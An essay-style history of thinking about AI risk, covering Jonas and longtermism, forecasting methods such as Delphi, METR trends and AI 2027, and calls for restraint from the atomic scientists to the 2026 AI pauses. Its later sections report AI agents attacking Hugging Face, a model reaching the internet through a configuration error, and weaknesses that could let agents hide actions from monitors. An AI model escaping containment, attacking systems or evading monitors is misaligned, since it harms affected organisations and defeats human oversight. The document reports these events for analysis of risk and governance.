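Jonas and the longtermist agree in the second case only because future lives count only towards the expected loss. Suppose that success would also let 2 per cent more people live over the whole future. The expected gain is then about 198 trillion lives, nearly twice the expected loss, and the longtermist should build. Jonas would still refuse. So would someone following Maxipok, because a larger population would not reduce the risk of disaster.

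In the final case, the gain is the same as in the original case, but not building also carries a 2 per cent chance of extinction from something the project would have prevented.

| Rule | If not building is safe | If not building carries a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, counting the living | Build: +910 million against 0 | Build: +910 million against −160 million |
| Expected value, counting 10¹⁶ future lives | Do not build: about −100 trillion against 0 | Build: about −100 trillion against −200 trillion |
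| Maxipok | Do not build: 99% chance of an okay outcome against 100% | Build: 99% against 98% |
| Jonas | Do not build | Unclear |

Jonas's answer is unclear because both choices now put humanity at stake. His exception seems to favour building, since the engineers would be trying to avert the greatest evil and not just to improve things. But he wrote the exception for a statesman who risks a nation, and ruled out means that could destroy humanity. He did not say what to do when humanity can be saved only by a smaller gamble with its existence. Taken literally, his "never" forbids both choices and so gives no answer. Letting the engineers take the smaller risk would be truer to his reasons, provided they had first looked hard for a safer way to remove the 2 per cent risk.

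Even then, Jonas's rule could give a different answer from the others about which risk is smaller. Suppose that nine of ten equally trusted forecasters put the danger of building at 0.5 per cent and the tenth puts it at 5.5 per cent, while all ten put the danger of not building at 2 per cent. The average for building is 1 per cent, so expected value favours building. Jonas would compare the worst forecast for each option, 5.5 per cent and 2 per cent, and refuse to build. His preference for bad forecasts is therefore a real alternative to expected value, but it also gives each side a reason to look for a forecaster who is more pessimistic about the option it opposes.

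Much therefore depends on who supplies the 2 per cent. A laboratory that expects a careless rival to build the same machine can present its own project as the smaller risk. Jonas excluded technological projects from his exception because he thought they aimed at progress rather than rescue. Laboratories that justify building AI as a defence against worse AI are claiming that exception, and Jonas would have wanted strong evidence that the threat was real and that their project would reduce it.

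### Jonas, longtermism and machines

Direct comparisons between Jonas and the longtermists seem rare. The Spanish-language paper *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) treats Jonas and Parfit as complementary, with Jonas supplying the reason we must ensure that humanity continues and Parfit the tools for thinking rigorously about this obligation. Their views are compatible when the only question is whether to prevent extinction, but they conflict when taking a small risk could bring a large enough gain, as in the case where success adds 2 per cent to the future population.

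The paper also aims to bring posthuman beings into the synthesis, which would be harder still. Jonas's imperative protects "genuine" human life, so a redesign of human nature could violate it even if everyone survived. In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, he also objected when Wiener and two colleagues described machines such as target-seeking torpedoes as purposeful. He argued that a torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one, because nothing matters to it, whereas an animal has purposes because it must keep feeding itself or die. If he was right, even a peaceful replacement of humans by digital minds would leave nothing he wanted to protect. But machines can do harm without having purposes of their own, so his view is no reason to fear them less.

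Jonas might also have questioned whether everything the engineers counted in their billion lives' worth of benefits was good. He wrote much of his book against the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who looked forward to a world where machines do the drudgery and work becomes a hobby. According to Claremont Review of Books, Jonas thought people in such a world would lose their dignity, because they would know that doing their work badly, or not at all, would do no real harm. Many people hope AI will bring about a world like Bloch's. An expected-value calculation could include this loss of dignity, but someone would first have to put a number on it.

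Jonas's politics are harder to defend. He wondered whether a well-meaning tyranny might cope with an ecological crisis better than a democracy, and whether its rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good. Dinneen argues that these passages belong to the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas presented tyranny as another frightening prospect so that people would restrain themselves while they still had the choice. He may well have intended this, but a ruler could read the same passages as permission. Cremer and Kemp's worry about longtermists with political influence therefore applies to Jonas too.

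## Forecasting as a method

Anyone who follows Jonas has to know what might go wrong, and anyone who calculates expected values also has to know how probable it is, so both depend on forecasters. In his 1902 lecture, *The Discovery of the Future*, H. G. Wells argued that forecasting could become a science. Geologists had reconstructed a past that nobody had witnessed, and in a passage that Beard and Torres quote, Wells hoped for a picture of the future that would be "just as certain, just as strictly science". He did not claim that anyone could foretell a particular person's life, and he compared the problem to tipping out a load of sand, where you can predict the shape of the heap but not where each grain will lie.

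Wells also listed ways humanity might end, including a plague, a poisonous comet and new animals that would prey on us. He admitted that he could not rule any of them out. He still dismissed them, relying on his faith that the world had a purpose and humanity a great destiny rather than on his new science.

### Asking the experts

After 1945 the RAND Corporation advised the US Air Force on plans that reached decades ahead. Olaf Helmer, a logician there, thought planners had to rely on experts' hunches about the distant future, so they should at least collect those hunches systematically. Meetings were a poor way to do this because people defer to the most eloquent speaker or defend an opinion just because they have already stated it. Helmer and his colleagues developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting or knowing who gave which answer.

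Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described an early and famous use of the method. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels considered subjects such as automation, space travel and war. On the panel for scientific breakthroughs, the four rounds went like this:

1. The experts listed inventions that they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years.
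2. They received the combined list of 49 items and said how probable it was that each would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used the answers to find the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance. They then took the median, or middle answer, and the range that held the middle half of the answers.
3. The experts saw these results, and those who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons.
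4. They saw the majority view beside the dissenters' reasons and answered again.

The experts' answers usually converged. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. It was still wide for distant events. When the median answer was 36 years away, the range ran from about 24 to 60 years. Answers can also converge without becoming more accurate, especially if someone changes the question.

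Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, and the middle half ran from 1985 to 2025. Finally they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to printed English questions, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. They presented this as a success for clearer wording, but the experts had ended up agreeing on when a machine would reach a test score, which is a much easier question than the first. The first question was close to the one Good asked a year later about an ultraintelligent machine.

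Even the easier forecast was at least thirty years too early, since no machine could read such questions and diagrams and answer them well before the 2020s. In RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts the forecasts of artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the successes. The failures include the forecast that the world's population would be 8 billion in 2100, since it had almost reached that figure by 2020.

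The automation panel worried about unemployment, and a third of its members expected social upheaval. Gordon and Helmer warned that most people might become "economically useless", which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Their other three warnings were about war, the unequal distribution of resources and the misuse of genetics. They did not warn of a machine that escapes control.

One panellist objected that publishing a forecast can change what happens. Gordon and Helmer answered that a forecaster can allow for this. Suppose a disaster has a 40 per cent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and for every 10 points in the published figure, people take precautions out of fear that lower the real chance by 5 points. Publishing 40 per cent would then lower the real chance to 20 per cent, while a forecast of about 27 per cent would be accurate because the real chance would also fall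 to about 27 per cent. But the exaggerated figure of 40 per cent leaves people safer, so a forecaster who agrees with Jonas that a warning should prove false has a reason to publish it.

RAND also tested the method. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reported experiments from the previous year in which groups estimated figures that the experimenters could look up. Anonymous feedback usually made the estimates more accurate, whereas face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate. The experiments did not test long-range forecasts, because nobody could look up the answers. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that the forecasts had been over-optimistic and that many contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

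### Scenarios and computer models

Herman Kahn, also at RAND, preferred scenarios, which are imagined sequences of events that show how one decision leads to the next. In *On Escalation* (1965) he described 44 steps from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war. Even an improbable scenario could help a government find the points where it could still stop. Helmer used a related technique, according to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*. He had experts play governments and other decision-makers in games, so that they had to deal with matters outside their specialties.

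Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, though it may make it seem more convincing. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about the break alone. Bostrom calls a similar error the "good-story bias", as Beard and Torres note, and warns that people may dismiss a dull scenario because nobody would make a film of it.

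Kahn also made plain forecasts. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, and said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the list. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) reports that a later panel of eight experts judged about 45 per cent of the forecasts accurate. The panel rated the forecast of widespread computer use in business highly and the forecast of human hibernation poorly. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he admits that they were vague about how far they meant to predict anything.

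*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, used a computer model of population, industry, food, raw materials and pollution. In the standard run, growth continues until raw materials run short, and then industry and population collapse during the twenty-first century. The book uses chromium to illustrate the danger of steady growth. At the 1970 rate of use, known reserves would last 420 years. If use grew by 2.6 per cent a year, they would last 95 years, and even five times the reserves would last only 154.

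Critics at the University of Sussex let technology improve steadily in the *Limits to Growth* model and found that the collapse could be postponed or avoided. The outcome therefore depended largely on what the modellers allowed to grow. The model was based on the work of Jay Forrester. Kasirzadeh uses his systems theory in her account of accumulative AI risk, so in her case the descent from this branch of futurism is documented.

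### What forecasters do now

Surveys of AI researchers resemble the first half of a Delphi study, in that they collect experts' forecasts but the experts don't exchange reasons. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers, far more than RAND ever asked. Respondents were randomly assigned different wordings of the questions. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but an even chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be about the same. The wording changed the date by 69 years, which casts doubt on any single figure from such a survey.

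The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the most important change to RAND's practice. Gordon and Helmer had already asked for probabilities, but Tetlock also scored the ones he collected, first in a study of political experts that he began in the 1980s and then in a tournament for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the score in 1950 for weather forecasts, so this part of the method did not come from RAND.

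Scoring works best when outcomes are known soon. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) points out that most questions in Tetlock's tournament covered only one to six months. He wanted to know how far Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for, could trust forecasts of ten years or more, but he learned little from the older ones. Many were too vague to judge, and few gave probabilities. As far as he could tell, even the forecasters behind the most prominent studies had never checked their forecasts. One of his vague examples is a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. That phrase comes from Gordon and Helmer's summary; their actual question was much more exact and specified an IQ score above 150.

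In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament that looks much more like Delphi. Experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent scores in earlier tournaments, estimated the risk of human extinction. They worked alone, then in teams, and then read other teams' reasons. The median expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Nobody could score these forecasts if extinction occurred, so the institute also rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

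Other forecasters extend a trend, as *The Limits to Growth* did. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, with length defined as the working time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Going from tasks of 16 hours to tasks of a working month, about 167 hours, takes 3.4 doublings, or about ten months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower. As with chromium, the forecast depends more on the growth rate than on the exact distance, and the curve doesn't show how long that rate will last. METR also says that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

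*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, is a scenario in Kahn's manner. In early 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that program better than any human and then speed up its research, much as Good expected. In one ending the company races ahead and its machines kill humanity, and in the other it slows down and a few people keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors prepared with games in which people played governments and companies, as Helmer's experts had. Unlike Kahn, they also published the calculations behind their dates so that others could criticise them. In one version of their model, each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. If the first takes four and a half months, they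 all fit within 45 months. A critic who writes as titotal objected that this assumption nearly fixes the date, regardless of what machines can do today.

The forecasters' methods resemble RAND's more closely than their references to RAND suggest. *AI 2027* mentions RAND's scale of how well companies protect their computers, but not RAND's scenarios. Muehlhauser discusses Kahn's career at RAND as evidence of how well forecasting works, not as the origin of his own methods. Jason Matheny, who had managed the government programme behind Tetlock's tournament, became head of RAND in 2022, but this personal link came too late to show that Tetlock's methods descend from Helmer's.

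### How the forecasts have done

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the predictor was writing, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. This is good evidence that the predictors were not following any reliable method, but weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. A 15-to-25-year prediction made in 1960 failed long ago, but one made in 2012 points to 2027 to 2037.

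More recent experts have instead underestimated AI progress, at least on tests. In the 2022 tournament, the experts put the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent. In July 2025 two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard. One surprise is weak evidence that a forecast was poor, but there have been others. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

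*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's superhuman programmers would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in early 2028 instead of March 2027. Self-grading deserves some suspicion, but the error they reported weakened their own case. The scenario's predictions for 2025 were still less wrong than the typical expert's 2022 forecasts about mathematics, though a year is a short test for a scenario whose boldest claims concern later years.

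### When general AI might arrive

Forecasts of general AI still differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from that spring. In July, Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, listed much earlier dates than the survey did.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a test of human-like conversation, does well on two written tests and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
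| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder conversation test, assembles a model car, answers expert questions and writes programs | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
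| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Much of the gap comes from differences between the questions. Someone could, without contradiction, expect a machine to assemble a model car by 2032 and to surpass nearly all lawyers, editors and accountants only in 2050. The institute's dates also make such AI seem closer than its experts' answers imply. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. Together, the two answers imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050.

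Grba (2025) complains in *Insidious Imaginaries* that vague terms such as "artificial general intelligence" leave room for unfounded claims. Forecasters avoid some of this vagueness by writing exact conditions, but then face the problem Gordon and Helmer had with the IQ test. The more exactly they define an event, the less certain it is that the event is the one people feared. A system could meet all of Metaculus's conditions and still be unable to run a company, let alone take control from humanity.

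### Nordmann's objection

In *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised writers who suppose that some technology becomes possible, name a consequence, and then treat that consequence as something that demands action now, forgetting that it is hypothetical. For example, one might suppose that brain implants will one day make some people far more intelligent, and end by calling for laws to protect everyone else. Nordmann thought that ethicists have limited attention, and that giving it to imagined futures leaves less for technologies that already affect people.

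Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI risk. They apply his objection to that field and quote his name for the error, a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". They want regulators to concentrate on how AI is embedded in society now, including who owns the infrastructure, because any future AI would have to develop from there. They also hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of extinction, but people can check many of the steps that would lead to it, such as whether AI agents complete longer tasks each year or break out of the systems meant to contain them.

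A writer can avoid the error Nordmann identified by stating how probable the conclusion is. Suppose a takeover requires three things to happen, and each has a one in three chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all three is one in 27, or about 4 per cent. Someone who treats the takeover as certain overstates its probability by a factor of 27. But a minister who makes no preparations because the danger is speculative is acting as if the chance were zero, which is also a gamble. Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculation would not protect ethicists' scarce attention. She thought they should ask where their attention would do the most good, which will sometimes be on an unlikely future.

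Gordon and Helmer were explicit that another major war was only a possibility. Their panel put the chance of one within 25 years at 20 per cent, which they still called "clearly intolerable", and they urged a major effort to prevent it. No such war came, but that doesn't show that the forecast was wrong or the effort wasted, since an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times out of five. Nordmann could answer that nuclear weapons already existed in 1964, so the only uncertainty was whether people would use them. By 2026 AI agents had broken into a real company, but nobody had built a superintelligence. His objection is therefore much weaker against rules for testing AI agents than against detailed plans for governing a superintelligence, which may never exist.

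## Whether to stop building: scientists' warnings and calls for restraint

Nordmann criticised ethicists who speculate about technologies that other people might build. Since 1945, several of the best-known warnings have come from people who built the technology. Heads of AI companies now warn about their own products. They compare themselves with the scientists who made the atomic bomb, and their critics make the same comparison.

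### The atomic scientists

When physicists first warned about nuclear weapons, they were arguing for work to begin. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt that a single nuclear bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. They feared that Germany would build one and asked him to support American research.

In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago used the Franck report to ask the US government not to use the bomb on Japan in a surprise attack. They also predicted a costly arms race. The government dropped two bombs that August. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), members of the same group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* four months later. They addressed the public because they thought politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure.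 Meanwhile, colleagues set up a federation in Washington to lobby officials.

The Doomsday Clock first appeared on the cover of the *Bulletin* in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, set it at seven minutes to midnight and later said this looked good to her eye. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the editor moved it to three minutes. It stood at 17 minutes in 1991 and at 90 seconds in early 2023. The clock shows the opinion of the people who set it, and the dangers they consider have changed. They added climate change in 2007 and disruptive technologies such as AI later, so the settings of two minutes in 1953 and 90 seconds in 2023 refer to different lists of dangers.

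The Pugwash Conferences worked through private contact between scientists. Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started them in 1957, two years after the manifesto against nuclear war. Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. At the meetings, scientists could discuss questions such as how to verify a test ban and take the results back to their governments. Beard and Bronson credit the meetings with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

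It is hard to say how much of this governments would have done anyway, but the spread of the bomb slowed. President Kennedy thought there might be 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s. By some estimates, up to 56 states have at some time been able to start a weapons programme, but only ten have built a weapon. People can therefore refrain from building something they know how to build, at least when it needs rare materials and other countries can detect the tests.

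### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists stopped earlier, before anyone was harmed. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later other researchers had a simple method for making recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different species, and many laboratories could soon have done what Berg had planned.

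In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American research, to consider writing rules. As far as anyone knows, laboratories put off the experiments.

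About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the moratorium with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the years passed without an accident.

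Restraint was easy in 1974 because the field was small, a few public agencies paid for most of it, and no company yet sold a product made this way. The biologists also asked for only a short delay and had a plan for using it. They were less successful at persuading outsiders that scientists should judge the risks of their own work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months while a panel of residents investigated them.

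### Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up some research for good. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because their products could copy themselves, so a single escaped germ or tiny machine could become billions. Nuclear weapons also needed rare materials and large factories, whereas a small group might one day need only knowledge to do harm with the new technologies. And companies were developing these technologies for profit, under pressure from competitors.

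Joy considered defences but rejected them. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy replied that the shield might attack the living world itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, a commitment that the 1972 treaty then extended to other countries. The example is weaker than Joy suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran a biological weapons programme until the end of the Cold War. Joy did expect verification to be difficult. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and scientists brave enough to report their employers.

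Joy became alarmed after he met the futurist Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and read part of his next book. One passage describes people who let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Readers learn only on the next page that its author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he judged the argument separately from its author and saw some merit in it.

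Kaczynski had read and admired Ellul, so some of Ellul's thought probably reached Joy through Kaczynski, whom Kurzweil had quoted. Joy also quoted Thoreau's remark about the railway, "We do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us", and Nietzsche on the danger of wanting truth at any price. He cited George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history that takes its title from Butler's letter. His essay is therefore one of the few texts that demonstrably draw on both the critics of technology and the prophets of superintelligence.

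### Building the defences first

Max More answered Joy within weeks, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought relinquishment could not work, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised both cures and weapons. If responsible people alone stopped, he argued, irresponsible people would be left with the most powerful tools. He therefore wanted open societies to develop these technologies faster while also working on defences. He accepted small, voluntary limits, such as designing nanomachines that stop working without an ingredient rarely found in nature.

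More also thought relinquishment was wrong because billions of people were ill or hungry, and he called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that everyone had learned to overlook. He found mere survival inadequate, so improving humanity's chance of survival would not have been a decisive reason for him to stop. Better evidence about the risks therefore could not have settled his disagreement with Joy.

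More's main example was nuclear weapons, whose spread people had failed to prevent even though the weapons are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. That judgment is too gloomy if the aim was to keep the number of nuclear states small. But his stricter standard, which counts any spread as failure, is reasonable for Joy's self-copying germ, because one failure might be enough to cause disaster.

In 2002, Bostrom named a more moderate form of the idea "differential technological development". He thought people could probably not prevent a technology with great commercial value, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, for example by delaying work that makes new germs possible while funding vaccines and sensors. More, by contrast, wanted to accelerate nearly everything.

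It also requires people to tell the two kinds apart, which is difficult with AI. In autumn 2026 OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its closed research environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own programs on other people's computers. Programmers had fixed the cause in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. OpenAI's agents were doing defensive work, but an attacker's agents would have needed the same skill. It protects people only if defenders look for flaws first and users install the repair in time.

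### From the Asilomar principles to the pauses of 2026

AI researchers openly imitated the biologists. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn helped to found, held a conference on AI at the same centre in Asilomar. In March 2023 the institute organised a letter that quoted the principles adopted at the conference and called for a pause. In 2025 it organised a statement on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation, published the one-sentence statement on extinction.

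| Appeal | What it called for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | 23 principles, including cooperation so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and strict control of self-improving systems | Over a thousand researchers signed, and nobody had to stop anything |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, with governments to step in if laboratories refused | Over 30,000 people signed, and no leading laboratory paused |
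| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Making the risk a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed and went on building |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | No government introduced a ban |

The heads of those three companies signed the statement, which contained no specific demands of them, but not the letter proposing that they pause. Elon Musk signed the pause letter the same month he set up a new AI company, xAI.

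In September 2026, Amodei (2026) himself called for a slowdown, though not a halt to training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies that he links to. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their systems safe, and outside evaluators, embedded in the companies as supervisors are in some banks, to confirm that they had.

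Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early. The models of that time could not do much to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for dangerous tendencies would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. His argument is fair for laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with one another, none of which depends on how capable the models are.

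Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed publicly. According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Altman had told his staff much the same but worried that competitors would not coordinate. Musk also approved, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, though he thought research would probably not slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Withholding them would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

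Governments were less willing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, compares the episode to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the bomb laboratory, confronting President Truman. President Trump refused to slow down, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. But the White House and China soon agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

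The companies' own pauses were short. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks after that, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

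Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training in August too. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident caused the delay, and that staff had used the time to fix over 18,000 security problems. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

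The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models might lead to a decisive level of ability. If Anthropic waits 14 days for each generation, as is its practice, the delay adds up to 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The waits of 60 to 90 days in his legal proposal would add 12 to 18 months, which roughly matches his stated aim.

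### How much the danger had shown itself

Russell and Einstein could point to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and had to infer only that nuclear weapons could make humanity extinct. Berg and his colleagues had no casualties to cite, and most of what they feared never happened. Joy had even less evidence and relied on predictions, including one that Drexler's molecular machines would quite likely be possible within 20 years. Nobody has built them yet.

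The AI warnings of 2023 resembled Joy's, but by late 2026 there was more evidence. AI agents had attacked a real company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a November report by METR on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI, though some key findings were blacked out in the public version. None of this proves that a machine could take control from humanity. Yet the biologists stopped on weaker evidence, so lack of proof cannot be the main reason AI companies have done so little. The biologists lost a few months' work by stopping, whereas an AI company could lose its customers.

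### Self-interest

The biologists also had interests at stake. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method for recombinant DNA, signed Berg's letter. Stanford applied for a patent on the method that November, during the moratorium, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. But the large profits came later, and the letter gave the biologists no advantage over rivals. Joy worked on software, so he was mostly asking other people to stop.

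Amodei's position is more awkward because, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slower one. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but concludes that even if Amodei is sincere, he should not have the power to police his own industry. A slowdown may also benefit the leading company by keeping its competitors behind it.

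Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, criticizes Anthropic more narrowly, for presenting a training delay to the public as leadership in safety after mentioning it to investors in October as a risk to its business. The second essay came out 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Nobody outside the company could check the delay, because none of them had seen the original training date. The post accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

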